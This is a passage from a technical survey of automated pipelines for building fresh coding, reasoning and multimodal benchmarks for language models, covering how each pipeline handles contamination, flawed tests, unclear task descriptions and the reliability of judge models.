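The clarity label is nearly worthless as a filter. It is no more accurate than calling every issue clear, and more than half of the issues it flags are clear. It did give the typedflow issue a 3, the worst score on the human raters' scale, but it misses four in five unclear issues. The extra training didn't help, since the original model scored 80% without it.

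The test label is somewhat informative. Human raters found flawed tests in 44% of all the examples and in 34% of those the model passed as sound, so filtering on the label would help somewhat, but a third of the remaining tasks could still have flawed tests. The complexity label is the most useful of the three. Keeping only tasks labeled quick reduces the share that need more than an hour from 24% to 10%. This label is also the only one that helped select the 294 benchmark tasks. These percentages come from SWE-bench's 12 projects, and the labels may be less accurate on the thousands of others.

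### Fresh tasks and SWE-bench Verified

Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025, using the same simple harness and five runs per model. Every model did worse on the fresh tasks. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% of the fresh tasks. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 18.1% to 11.2%, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell only from 11.3% to 9.3%.

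Such a gap could come from contamination, but also from harder or more defective tasks, or from differences between the projects the tasks are drawn from. OpenAI screened SWE-bench Verified for unclear issues and unfair tests, though imperfectly. Nobody did this for SWE-rebench, and its team acknowledges that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone.

Comparing two versions of the same model removes some of these differences, because both face the same tasks. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the December version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but trailed it by 0.6 points on the fresh tasks. This could mean that the newer version had learned more about the old benchmark than about programming. But on SWE-rebench tasks from January, the March version was ahead by 2.6 points, so the evidence is mixed.

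Scores on the fresh tasks also showed little sign of a drop between January and the spring. Only GPT-4.1 declined noticeably, from 31.1% to 26.7%. The whole benchmark has 294 tasks, so a change of four or five points between two groups of months could easily be chance. The published standard errors don't account for this, because they measure how much a model's score varies between runs, not how much it would vary with a different sample of tasks.

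SWE-bench-Live, a Microsoft benchmark that began with 1,319 Python tasks from 93 projects, provides a similar comparison. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the coding agent OpenHands under identical settings on both SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 43.20% of tasks, and SWE-bench-Live, where it solved 19.25%. To see whether familiar projects explained the gap, they separated out the 216 new tasks from projects already in SWE-bench. The agent solved 22.96% of those and 18.89% of the rest. This four-point difference is much smaller than the 24-point gap between the two benchmarks, and it could be due to chance because one group had only 216 tasks.

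The agent's score also stayed roughly level across issues from early 2024 to early 2025. Older fixes had more time to enter the training data, so the agent should have scored higher on older issues if merely having a fix in that data raised scores much. This suggests that a large part of the gap comes from the tasks themselves. Contamination may still have raised scores on SWE-bench Verified, because people had copied and discussed its tasks far more than ordinary bug fixes.

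### More languages, and agents that build the environment

Python is an easy language to start with because most projects use similar tools to install packages and run tests. Other languages vary more, so later pipelines usually let an agent experiment inside a container, an isolated copy of a computer system. SWE-bench-Live uses an agent called RepoLaunch, which reads the project's instructions, chooses a starting image, tries commands, searches the web when something fails, and passes the result to a second agent to check. In the first version, Zhang and colleagues also filtered the Python package index to offer only versions released by the date of the code, so that the installer wouldn't fetch libraries too new for the code to handle.

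*RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to C and C++, C#, Java, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and Rust. It produced 1,077 tasks from 8,100 pull requests and another 65 from 600 Windows-specific issues. Failed builds caused only a small share of the losses. A language model rejected 59% of the 8,100 pull requests at the start because their descriptions were unreliable. RepoLaunch then built 81% of the rest, and a further 10% dropped out when it tried to produce reusable commands and readable test results. More than half of the survivors failed the last check, usually because no test went from failing to passing. Go had the highest overall yield, about 20%, and C# the lowest, just under 10%. The average launch cost about $1.70.

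Li and colleagues checked 100 successful builds by hand and found two incomplete ones, both of which a later stage had rejected. This check is good evidence about the builds but provides little evidence on whether each test matches its issue, which was the main problem in OpenAI's audits.

The Nebius team also switched to an agent for its second version, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026). The team started with 29.5 million pull requests and kept the 583,809 that had tests, a linked issue and a reasonably active project. Of these, 41,349 had at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it, and 33,049 remained after a check of the issue text. Finally, the team ran each remaining task three times and dropped those with inconsistent results, leaving 32,079 tasks in 20 languages.

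In a trial on 103 tasks with known setups, a fixed sequence of steps like the one in the first version succeeded 12.1% of the time. The best agent succeeded 27.1% of the time with one attempt and 62.7% with ten. The full run allowed only one attempt per project, so more attempts would probably recover many more tasks. The model calls for all 21,692 projects cost around $1,900, or about nine cents per project. Testing the tasks took much more computing, including some 26,400 hours to build the environments.

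V2 has three language models judge each issue and keeps it only if all three find it adequate. A single judge using the chosen prompt was right about 83% of the issues it flagged as unclear, but it flagged only 10% of those that human raters had called unclear. Three judges should catch more, though Badertdinov and colleagues give no figure for the three together. They also tag tasks with likely defects, and these tags seem more useful. On a small sample, with three attempts per task, GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the tasks tagged as clean and 6% of those tagged with a problem. But the tags could partly reflect difficulty, because the samples were matched only on language and fix size.

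*SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025), from the company Turing, gives its language model less freedom. People write templates for each programming language, and the model fills in versions and commands. On the same 2,377 Python pull requests, this produced about 2.4 times as many working environments as an earlier agent that extracted commands from documentation. The full pipeline turned 137,048 pull requests into 11,133 tasks in 11 languages. It produced a usable environment in 41% of cases for Python and Go projects, and in about 10% for C, C++ and C#.

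Turing also hired 82 people to check tasks by hand, but only tasks that strong models had failed. Its automated review of model attempts also focuses on failures. Reviewing failures is a sensible way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but it cannot find tests that accept wrong ones, because a wrong solution that passes appears to be a success.

### Tests that cannot run before the fix

The pipelines differ in what they count as a failing test. *SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses only a test program's exit code, the number the program returns when it finishes. Zero means everything passed, and any other number means a failure or an error. When people inspected 2,085 test logs, their findings matched the exit code every time. Using the exit code avoids writing a separate parser for each project's output, but it doesn't show which test failed.

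Exit codes were less reliable for choosing tasks. People rejected 60 of the 778 cases that appeared to go from failing to passing, and in all 60 the tests had not run before the fix. In one case, from the Python library attrs, the fix added a function named `to_bool`, and the new tests imported that name, so they crashed on the old code. The Pylint task that required `get_annotation` has the same fault. Guo and colleagues argue that benchmarks should exclude such tasks.

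Wang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in SWE-Bench++. When the old code won't build with the new tests, they take this as a sign that the pull request added a feature and keep it. Excluding all such cases would remove much ordinary programming work, since new features usually need new names. In a hand-labelled sample of SWE-Bench++, 38.5% of issues were feature requests, compared with about 9% in SWE-bench. To make these tasks fair, the pipeline adds missing function signatures to the description.

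Both positions are reasonable, but only if the hints are complete. A feature request is a fair task if its description includes the necessary names; otherwise the solver has to guess them. RepoLaunch also accepts tests that did not run before the fix, so its tasks depend heavily on the first language-model screening. SWE-rebench was more cautious and left tests that crashed on missing names out of its 294 tasks.

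The yields below are not directly comparable because they have different starting points. For example, SWE-Factory began with 12 popular projects, while SWE-rebench V2 tried more than 21,000.

| Pipeline | Languages | Tasks kept | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | Python | 21,336 of 153,400 (14%) | None on individual tasks |
| SWE-bench-Live, multi-language | 6 groups | 1,077 of 8,100 (13%) | 100 builds |
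| SWE-rebench V2 | 20 | 32,079 of 583,809 (5%) | None on individual tasks |
| SWE-Bench++ | 11 | 11,133 of 137,048 (8%) | A subset that strong models failed |
| SWE-Factory | 4 | 269 of 671 (40%) | Test results before and after each fix |

### Repairing tasks instead of discarding them

In less common programming languages, strict filters can leave too few tasks to be useful. In *Longtail-SWE*, Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) therefore try to repair defective tasks. Their benchmark, released in November 2026, has 202 tasks in 13 languages, including Haskell, Kotlin, Swift and R.

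An agent first installs the project and corrects obvious faults in the tests. A *solver* model then attempts the task. A *judge* reads the attempt, its test results, the task description, the tests and the reference answer, and decides whether the model or the task was at fault. If the task was at fault, a *repairer* changes the tests or adds clarifications to the description, but it cannot change the reference answer. The pipeline then runs the revised tests on the code before and after the original fix. The cycle of solving, judging and repairing repeats until three different judge models have accepted the task. The tasks that went forward needed 4.2 rounds on average.

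Dobrovolskii and colleagues then removed most of the tasks that a smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, solved three times out of three. People and models used thousands of stored attempts to review the remaining 237 tasks, and dropped 35 they could not repair. From the same 3,261 candidates, the SWE-rebench V2 method would have supplied only 68 of the final 202 tasks.

On 63 tasks whose descriptions did not change, the same patches from Claude Opus 5.5 passed 29.1% of the time with the old tests and 67.2% with the repaired ones. In one Erlang task, a setting had to accept a second type of text. All three patches did this, but the old tests also required the program to convert the first type, which nobody had asked for. Repairs could also make tests stricter. A Haskell task required removing certain code throughout a project, and one patch passed the old tests despite leaving five instances behind,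 all of which the repaired tests caught.

The team also had one judge model examine 364 tasks built with the V2 method, and it found at least one defect in 328 of them (90.1%). That figure may be too high, because the judges tend to reject good tasks. In a separate check, two engineers examined 65 tasks and agreed on a final verdict for each. The panel of three judges caught 49 of the 51 defective tasks but also rejected 7 of the 14 good ones. If the single judge made errors at the same rates, about 87% of the 364 tasks would have a real defect. The true share could be well below that, since the error rate on good tasks is based on only 14 examples, but it would still be high even though the tasks had already passed the execution checks.

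People also find these defects hard to spot. Before comparing notes, the two engineers disagreed on 25 of the 65 tasks, and they eventually decided that 21 of those were defective. A single reviewer would therefore have missed many defects.

Repairing a task description can change what the task measures. The description of one Julia task grew from 68 words to 401 as the repairer spelled out everything the tests checked. The longer version is fairer, but it measures how well a model follows a detailed specification more than how well it works out what a user wants. Some of the models that Dobrovolskii and colleagues evaluate, including the top scorer, Opus 5.5 (81.5%), also helped build or review the tasks. If the revisions reflect how those models read a task, their scores may be too high. The 65-task check covered several stages of the pipeline, so the error rate of the finished benchmark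 is still unknown.

### LiveBench and sources outside code

LiveBench applies the same idea to mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. Its questions draw on recent mathematics competitions, research abstracts, news articles, film synopses and public datasets, along with harder versions of older puzzles. Answers are scored by fixed rules rather than by a language model. In one task, a program shuffles the sentences of a recent film synopsis, and the model has to restore the order. The score depends on how close the model's order is to the original. In another, the program adds spelling mistakes to a research abstract, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else.

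Creating problems by altering a text avoids the main weakness of the coding pipelines, their reliance on tests written for a different purpose. The program already has the answer because it made the alteration. However, this method offers a narrower choice of tasks, and some of them, such as unscrambling film plots, are ones few people need done. A rule that checks for one correct output also can't assess open-ended work.

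LiveBench's developers planned to replace part of the question set every month, so that all of it would be new after six months, and to delay publishing the latest questions. Releases have been less regular, with none between November 2024 and April 2025. Akhtar and colleagues also found that new questions did not keep the leading models' scores distinguishable. For example, a newer synopsis is no harder to unscramble for a model that has learned the task.

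## Generating questions from new facts, documents and templates

The coding pipelines and LiveBench reuse material that people wrote for other purposes, so their questions are limited to what has been published. Other pipelines generate new questions, which lets developers choose almost any subject. However, these questions don't come with an answer that a maintainer has already accepted, so each pipeline needs its own way of getting the reference answer right. Some pipelines start from a recently changed fact, some from a document or task description, and others from a template or older question that software can vary.

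### Facts that changed after the cutoff

Recent text often contains old knowledge. A new exam may repeat a well-known problem, and a website may republish a coding puzzle that was in models' training data years ago. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *AntiLeakBench* to LiveBench and similar benchmarks, whose texts are screened by date but not for whether their content is new. AntiLeakBench includes only questions about facts that changed after a model's training cutoff.

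The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. Each entry links a subject to an object through a relation, and many entries have start and end dates. The pipeline works as follows:

1. It groups entries with the same subject and relation and sorts them by start date. For the footballer Lionel Messi and the relation "member of sports team", the list has Paris Saint-Germain from August 2021 and Inter Miami from 15 July 2023.
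2. It keeps the new entry if the object changed after the cutoff. It skips players who returned to their old team, because the old answer would be right again.
3. It finds a version of the Wikipedia article from after the change, here 16 July 2023, and checks that the summary names both Messi and Inter Miami.
4. It fills in a question template for that relation, which asks what sports team Messi is a member of. The reference answer is Inter Miami, along with the club's other names.

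The model receives the article with the question, so it has to find the answer in the text rather than recall it. A multiple-choice version offers the right answer, the outdated one, "Unknown" and a random answer from another item. In one item about Messi, the random answer is "Prime Minister of Romania", so only two of the four options are teams.

The reference answer is correct as long as Wikidata and Wikipedia are correct. Three graduate students checked 200 items and judged about 97% of the answers accurate. People also picked the relations and wrote the question templates, so only the later updates can be made without human labour.

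Developers can make the questions harder by adding irrelevant articles to the prompt or by asking questions that link several facts, such as who coaches Messi's team. Seven extra articles lengthen the average prompt from about 7,200 words to 54,500. Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter open model, gave exactly the right answer to 82.7% of the basic questions, 51.8% with seven extra articles, and 24.0% when the questions also linked several facts. GPT-4o scored slightly higher with the extra articles (84.8%) than without them (81.2%).

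Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on facts that changed before and after their training cutoffs, and most models' scores fell after the cutoff. GPT-4o mini's scores held steady until its October 2023 cutoff and then declined. The paper charts most of these trends and gives numbers only for Mistral-Nemo. Mistral-Nemo's share of correct multiple-choice answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5% over the period tested, while its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%.

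Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination inflates scores on the older facts. Mistral-Nemo's scores support this only weakly. The 819 basic questions cover five intervals between May 2023 and July 2024, with about 160 questions in each, so a fall of 5.5 points could be chance. Only the last interval comes after the model's listed cutoff of April 2024. Wu and colleagues suggest that scores can fall before a cutoff because the web has had less time to write about recent events.

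The two groups of questions are also hard to compare, because the article agrees with the model's training data only for facts from before the cutoff. For a later fact, the training data may point to Paris Saint-Germain while the article names Inter Miami. The rise in outdated answers suggests that this conflict explains part of the drop in scores. Scores on new facts therefore measure how far a model relies on a document over its training data, as well as its reading comprehension.

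Wu and colleagues call the benchmark "strictly contamination-free", but this depends on accurate dates. They had to estimate the cutoffs of three of the 12 models. News of a change can also come before its start date in Wikidata, since clubs announce transfers before they take effect. Familiar patterns, one of the five routes by which contamination reaches a score, remain possible because every question about a player's team has the same wording. An edition also expires once a newer model has trained on the changes. Web access matters less than usual because the prompt already contains the answer.

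### Documents that a user supplies

A company may want to test models on its own manuals, which Wikidata doesn't cover. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source pipeline that turns any collection of documents into a test. For example, a town council could supply a notice containing the sentence "The ferry will run every 40 minutes from 1 June."

YourBench first converts the notice to plain text with simple formatting and describes any pictures in words. It then splits the text into chunks. Once a chunk reaches a minimum length, it ends when the next sentence differs enough in meaning or would make the chunk too long. The pipeline also joins random chunks from different parts of a document, so that some questions require facts from more than one place. A language model summarizes the whole document, because a chunk such as a table may make little sense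 alone.

Several designer models then receive the summary and a chunk. Each writes questions, answers and word-for-word quotations that support the answers. For example, a question might be how often the ferry will run from June, with the answer "every 40 minutes". Using several models produces a wider range of questions, since each tends to write different kinds.

To check that a quotation really comes from the document, YourBench compares it with the most similar stretch of the chunk:

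score = 100 × 2*m* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the lengths of the quotation and the matching stretch, and *m* is the number of characters they share in the same order. The pipeline drops a question if the average score of its quotations is 85 or less. This allows for small copying errors, even when they change the meaning. If a designer model misquotes the ferry notice as "every 30 minutes", 47 of the 48 characters still match, so the score is 98 and the wrong answer would pass. The formula also doesn't test whether a correct quotation supports the answer.

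Finally, the pipeline groups questions with nearly the same meaning and keeps one from each group. A question from a large group counts for more in the final score, on the theory that a fact is important if several models generated questions about it.

Twenty trained annotators judged 2,000 of the questions, with three ratings for each, and found about 85% valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the source. The criteria did not include the correctness of the reference answer, so the share of sound items could be lower. Results also varied by designer model. OpenAI's o3-mini scored lowest for variety, but 96% of its questions were valid. Qwen2.5 32B scored highest for variety, with 81% valid.

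Shashidhar and colleagues also tried to reproduce part of MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. They gave the pipeline a few Wikipedia pages for each of seven subjects and ran eight models on both the new questions and the originals. Generating the questions cost less than $15 in total. They report that the models ranked in the same order by average score on both versions. Several of the reported averages don't match the subject scores beside them, but recalculating the averages from those scores still gives the same order on both versions.

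The perfect match probably involved some luck. On the original questions, the models in second, third and fourth place averaged 83.4%, 80.3% and 77.6%. On the generated ones, they averaged 69.9%, 69.6% and 69.3%. Gaps that small are within sampling error, so another batch of questions might have changed the order. The new test was also much worse at distinguishing a model with 7 billion parameters from models ten times its size. For individual subjects, the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.38.

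Shashidhar and colleagues describe the generated questions as harder, and every model's average score fell. But in virology and anatomy, seven of the eight models scored higher on them. In social science, Llama 3 70B dropped from 92.0% to 50.5%, and seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 53%. When strong and weak models all miss about half the questions, some of those questions may be faulty. YourBench controls difficulty mainly through its instructions to write "basic" or "advanced" questions and through the joined chunks.

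How much contamination remains depends on the documents. The Wikipedia pages used in the MMLU experiment were almost certainly in the models' training data, so that experiment did not prevent contamination through them. For other tests, the team collected 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025, which would have been new to the models of the time. A company's private manuals would stay out of training data for longer. A model with web access could still look up anything in a public document.

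### A description of what to test

Sometimes a developer knows which ability to measure but has no documents to work from. AutoBencher, a 2024 system by Xiang Lisa Li and others, has a language model propose topics, retrieve information about them from databases and write questions with answers. In *BENCHAGENTS*, Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) point out that this approach is hard to extend beyond question answering. They divided the work among four agents, each a copy of GPT-4o with its own instructions, and had a human developer review the results at every stage.

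One of their two benchmarks is about scheduling meetings. The planning agent lists what can vary, such as the number of people and days, and the constraints a meeting might have to satisfy. The generation agent writes code that picks values and turns them into a request. The verification agent checks each request, and the evaluation agent writes the grader. The developer can edit the plan and the code before they run, and here added limits on how many blocks of free time a person has each day.

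In an example from the agents' instructions, three people need to meet for an hour. On Monday, the first is free from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 17:00, and the second from 15:00 to 18:00. The third is free from 10:00 to 11:00, from 13:00 to 16:00 and from 18:00 to 19:00. They can only meet from 15:00 to 16:00. If everyone also needs 15 free minutes before and after the meeting, no time on Monday works.

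A program can find which slots suit everyone by trying each one, so nobody has to write a reference answer. The grader checks a proposed time against each constraint. The same calculation measures difficulty, since a request is harder when fewer of the available slots suit everyone. GPT-4o's success rate fell steadily as requests became harder by this measure.

This works less well when a program cannot check the answer. The second benchmark asks for long texts that meet conditions such as mentioning a topic in a certain paragraph. Only 73% of the drafts passed the check that all the conditions could be met together, because the generation agent often wrote contradictory ones. Another language model does this check, and the pipeline discards the drafts that fail. On 50 drafts, the model's verdicts on this check matched those of human annotators 76% of the time, so the pipeline probably kept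 some impossible tasks and discarded some good ones.

BenchMaker, which Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, needs no human review of its items. The user describes an ability in words, and GPT-4o mini writes multiple-choice questions to test it. Yuan and colleagues first set ten criteria for judging such a generator:

- **Credibility:** the answer is correct, and the question tests the requested ability.
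- **Diversity:** the questions vary in wording, meaning and the knowledge they require.
- **Difficulty:** the difficulty labels are accurate, and the hardest questions challenge strong models.
- **The benchmark as a whole:** scores agree with those on a human-made test, rewording the request hardly changes them, and generation is quick and cheap.

For each item, the model receives randomly chosen attributes that steer it away from its usual subjects. It writes a question, an explanation, the options and the answer, checks its work after each step, and starts again if it finds an error. It then answers its own question several times. If the most common answer differs from the reference answer, the model compares the two explanations and picks one.

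These attempts also supply the difficulty label, which is the share that disagree with the reference answer, so four disagreements in ten attempts give a label of 0.4. This worked much better than asking the model how hard a question was. On questions modelled on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the disagreement measure had a correlation of 0.415 with the test models' real error rates, compared with 0.089 for the model's own estimate.

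BenchMaker shows the designer model some of the most difficult items it has written so far and asks for a harder one, with advice on what makes such questions difficult. New items could end up too similar to these examples, so the model writes five candidates and keeps the one whose wording differs most from the examples.

Yuan and colleagues added these methods one at a time and compared the results with MATH, a human-made set of competition problems. Another language model, Qwen-Plus, scored how sound the items were. It tended to give lower scores when it wrote longer analyses, so the team corrected for length. They also set the score for the human-made items to 1.

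| Version of the generator | Soundness of items | Correlation of difficulty labels with real error rates | Error rate on the hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.665 | 0.109 | 63.5% |
| With diversity methods | 0.623 | 0.115 | 62.8% |
| With checks after each step | 0.924 | 0.162 | 55.7% |
| With comparison of conflicting answers | 1.019 | 0.175 | 51.5% |
| With labels from repeated attempts | 1.019 | 0.403 | 51.5% |
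| With hard items as examples | 0.994 | 0.451 | 68.3% |
| Full BenchMaker, with advice on difficulty | 0.930 | 0.434 | 76.8% |
| Human-made MATH | 1.000 | 0.143 | 75.2% |

As the checks removed errors, the questions seemed to become easier. Yuan and colleagues suggest that wrong reference answers had made the models look worse than they were. The last two methods made the test harder again but lowered its soundness. One likely reason is that a wrong reference answer also causes disagreement, so the pipeline may treat a flawed question as a hard one and use it as an example for generating the next question.

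In a manual check, six of 80 items were faulty. Three had wrong answers, and three had no correct option. Qwen-Plus flagged only three of the six. The 7.5% error rate is reasonable for a quick comparison, but with only 80 items checked, the true rate could be twice as high.

Yuan and colleagues argue that such errors need not affect which model scores higher. If a share *K* of the items is faulty and two models do equally well on the faulty items, the true gap is the observed gap divided by 1 − *K*. With 7.5% faulty items, an observed gap of 4 points means a true gap of 4.3. The argument fails if one model is more likely to share the designer model's mistakes, because that model then gains points on faulty items.

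The ACL conference version of *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.969 between 21 models' scores on a test generated by BenchMaker and their scores on MMLU-Pro. Each item cost about $0.005 and took 0.38 minutes with GPT-4o mini, so a 500-question test would cost about $2.50. This version describes BenchMaker as comparable to human-made benchmarks on "most metrics", rather than "all metrics" as in the 2025 version.

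BenchMaker is the weakest of these methods against contamination. Its questions are new, but the designer model writes them from what it learned in training, and other models have probably learned much the same things. The request never mentions MMLU-Pro, which Yuan and colleagues take as protection against copying, but GPT-4o mini may have seen MMLU-Pro questions during training and could still reproduce parts of them.

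### Templates with variables

For problems with a calculable answer, a program can do much of the work. A person writes one question with gaps, a range of values for each gap, the conditions they must meet and a formula for the answer. For example:

- **Question:** *Name* buys *n* boxes of *k* pencils, keeps *p* pencils and shares the rest equally among *c* children. How many does each child get?
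- **Values:** *n* from 3 to 9; *k* is 6, 8, 10 or 12; *p* from 2 to 9; *c* from 2 to 6.
- **Condition:** *c* divides *nk* − *p* exactly.
- **Answer:** (*nk* − *p*) / *c*

If the program draws *n* = 6, *k* = 8, *p* = 6 and *c* = 3, the answer is (48 − 6) / 3 = 14. If it draws 7, 10, 5 and 4, each child would get 16.25 pencils, so the program rejects the values. Changing *p* to 6 gives 64 / 4 = 16, which the program accepts. Of the 1,120 possible combinations, 322 meet the condition, and changing the name multiplies the number of different texts.

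The formula guarantees the right answer only if it was written correctly, and one wrong formula spoils every question from that template. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) therefore used several checks in *GSM-Symbolic*, which turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates. Software confirmed that the original numbers met the template's conditions and gave the original answer. People reviewed ten random questions from each template and, after the models were tested, any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

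Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each problem, which made 50 test sets of 100 questions, and ran 25 models. Scores varied widely between sets that differed only in names and numbers, with a gap between the best and worst set of more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The team took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone might explain the whole spread. For a model that solves 80% of such questions, the standard error on a set of 100 is 4 points, so the best and worst of 50 random sets could easily differ by 15 points or more.

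For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the 100 original questions was towards the high end of that model's range on the new sets. The models may have seen the originals in training. Alternatively, the original numbers may happen to be easier, which would raise every model's score on them, so the 21 cases are not 21 separate pieces of evidence of contamination. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names.

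Templates also give precise control over difficulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues added steps to the problems, and scores fell as the number of steps grew. In a separate test, they inserted a detail that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, and some scores fell by as much as 65%. In the pencil problem, such a detail would be that two of the boxes were red. The team suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

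Those results are for models from 2024, and they varied between models. GPT-4o, one of the strongest tested, scored almost as well when the names and numbers changed, which fits poorly with the idea that every language model had merely memorised the old problems.

New numbers prevent a model from repeating a memorised answer but do little to stop it from applying a formula it learned in training. A developer can generate thousands of pencil problems for training, and a model that learns (*nk* − *p*) / *c* can solve all 322 combinations. Template tests therefore stay useful longer if the templates are private or if developers keep writing new ones.

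### Rewriting existing questions

A language model can change an old question more freely than a template can. *ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make questions from GSM8K and two other benchmarks harder while still testing the same skills. GPT-4o first describes the ability each question tests, then writes five new versions with answers. It also judges these versions and removes any that look wrong or test something else.

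Three of six small models then answer the remaining versions, and the pipeline keeps the ones they do worst on as examples for the next round. After three rounds, it selects the version the models did worst on. The pipeline uses several models because a question that only one model gets wrong may reflect a quirk of that model. Using several models also made the test harder. The best model missed 41.4% of the final GSM8K questions, compared with 36.3% when the pipeline used a single model for feedback.

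Selecting questions that models fail also favours faulty ones, as it may in BenchMaker. In one published failure, a rewritten problem about distances asked for a comparison that required a time limit but didn't give one, making it unsolvable. The rewrite also introduced division, which the original had not tested. Three experts checked 100 rewritten GSM8K questions and judged that 96 were correct and 95 tested the same skill as the originals. At that rate, faulty questions would explain only about four percentage points of the best model's 41.4% error rate.

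Liu and colleagues measure the result with two formulas from AutoBencher. Difficulty is 100% minus the best model's score, and it rose from 9.9% to 41.4% on GSM8K. Separability is the average distance between the models' scores and their mean, a simple measure of how well a benchmark distinguishes between models. It fell from 15.2 to 12.2 points on GSM8K and also fell on the other two benchmarks in the default setup, although the paper's abstract describes an improvement.

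They also report better "fairness", meaning that failures are spread more evenly across models. They calculate it as 100% minus the average distance of the models' failure rates from their mean. A failure rate is 100% minus a score, so fairness is always 100% minus separability, and no rewrite can improve both. On GSM8K, fairness rose from 84.8 to 87.8, and separability fell by the same amount.

The rewriting also changed the ranking. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 74.1% to 26.4%, while Mistral 7B fell only from 52.2% to 39.4% and moved from fifth place to third. If the Llama model had memorised more of GSM8K, the new ranking would be more accurate. But the pipeline also chose questions that were hard for these same six models, which could itself have changed the ranking, and Liu and colleagues ran no experiment to separate the two effects.

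Rewriting also allows soft contamination, because a model trained on GSM8K could keep some of its advantage on the rewritten version.

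## Agents that build a whole benchmark

BENCHAGENTS and BenchMaker both start from a description of an ability, but BENCHAGENTS needs a developer to review every stage, and BenchMaker writes its questions from the designer model's memory. Newer systems give the whole job to agents, which are language models that work through many steps with tools such as web search and a command line. The user states what to measure, and the agents find source material, write the items and return a benchmark that is ready to run. People may then check only a sample of the items, so developers need another way to judge the benchmark's quality. Some rely on the scores of an answerer panel, which limits what the finished benchmark can show about the models on that panel.

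### From one request to 200 items

*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchHarness, a system that makes tests from existing datasets of text, images and sound. Earlier versions of the paper called it Benchmark Agent. A user might ask for a test of whether a model can understand one speaker while others are talking. The system divides the work between a planner and an executor.

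The planner has three agents. A design agent splits the request into one to three subtasks. A grounding agent searches a pool of datasets and inspects samples. For each promising dataset, it writes a blueprint, a short note on how the data could serve the subtask. An allocation agent then decides how many items each dataset should supply. If no dataset suits a subtask, the design agent has to revise that subtask.

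The executor turns each source sample into one item. In a published example, the request is for a test of reasoning about animals, and the sample is a photograph of a German Shepherd with its breed label. The executor works as follows:

1. It thinks of two or three ways to use the sample and searches the web for supporting facts. Here it learns that the breed traditionally kept sheep within the boundaries of a grazing area.
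2. It picks one design, in which the dog and its human handlers divide up the herding duties.
3. It writes the item. The question is which change of duties would take away the breed's typical role but leave the dog with useful work. For audio items, the executor can also turn text into speech, overlap voices, or add noise and music.
4. It reviews the draft, repairs it once if necessary, and accepts or rejects the result.

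This division of labour seems to help. Xiong and colleagues gave four language models the same requests and tools, both as single agents and inside BenchHarness. With BenchHarness, model judges' average ratings on a 100-point scale rose from 78.2 to 92.1 for how well the items tested the requested ability, and from 91.2 to 95.8 for valid answers.

### Sixteen benchmarks and their review

Xiong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol as the designer model to build 16 benchmarks of 200 items each. Seven combine images and text, five combine audio and text, and four use all three. Two reviewers independently judged the same 50 items from each benchmark, and an item passed only if both approved it. On average, 99.1% of the items made real use of the supplied material, and 99.6% required the requested ability. Reviewers also checked the reference answers to all 3,200 items and found 98.2% of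 the items correct and 59 with errors.

These results are better than those for YourBench or BenchMaker, but the review was more lenient in some ways. An item passed the second test if just one step of a reasonable solution required the ability. The reviewers also had help from GPT-6.1-Sol when they checked the answers. If that model had written a wrong answer because of an error in its knowledge of art history, it would probably have repeated the error when helping the reviewer. GPT-6.1-Sol was also one of the two model judges, so its high ratings add little evidence. The true error rate could easily be higher than 1.8%, especially for the items on medicine and art history, where reviewers may have relied most on the model.

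GPT-6.1-Sol also took the tests and averaged about 95% on the seven image benchmarks, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash at 92%. It may be the better model, or it may agree with the reference answers because it wrote them. Xiong and colleagues emphasise that eight of the nine open-weight models averaged below 65%, so the tests do separate weaker models from stronger ones. But Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol were less than half a point apart on average, so the benchmarks were already close to saturation for the best models when they were released.

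For six of the benchmarks, the source datasets had their own tasks scored by accuracy, so the team ran the same models on the old and new versions. The models scored between 80% and 100% on the original samples and 5.8 to 72.7 points lower on the generated items. The gaps between pairs of models widened by 2.9 to 27.3 points. Old material can therefore supply harder tests, but the new items often measure a different ability, such as reasoning about a dog breed's history rather than recognising the breed.

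The Scene Misdirection benchmark, an extreme case, pairs a photograph with recorded speech and written text that both support the same wrong interpretation. Two of the five models tested scored 1.5%, far below chance on multiple-choice questions, so they must have followed the misleading speech and text almost every time. As with AntiLeakBench's questions about changed facts, the score depends heavily on which source a model relies on.

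### Public data and one model's mistakes

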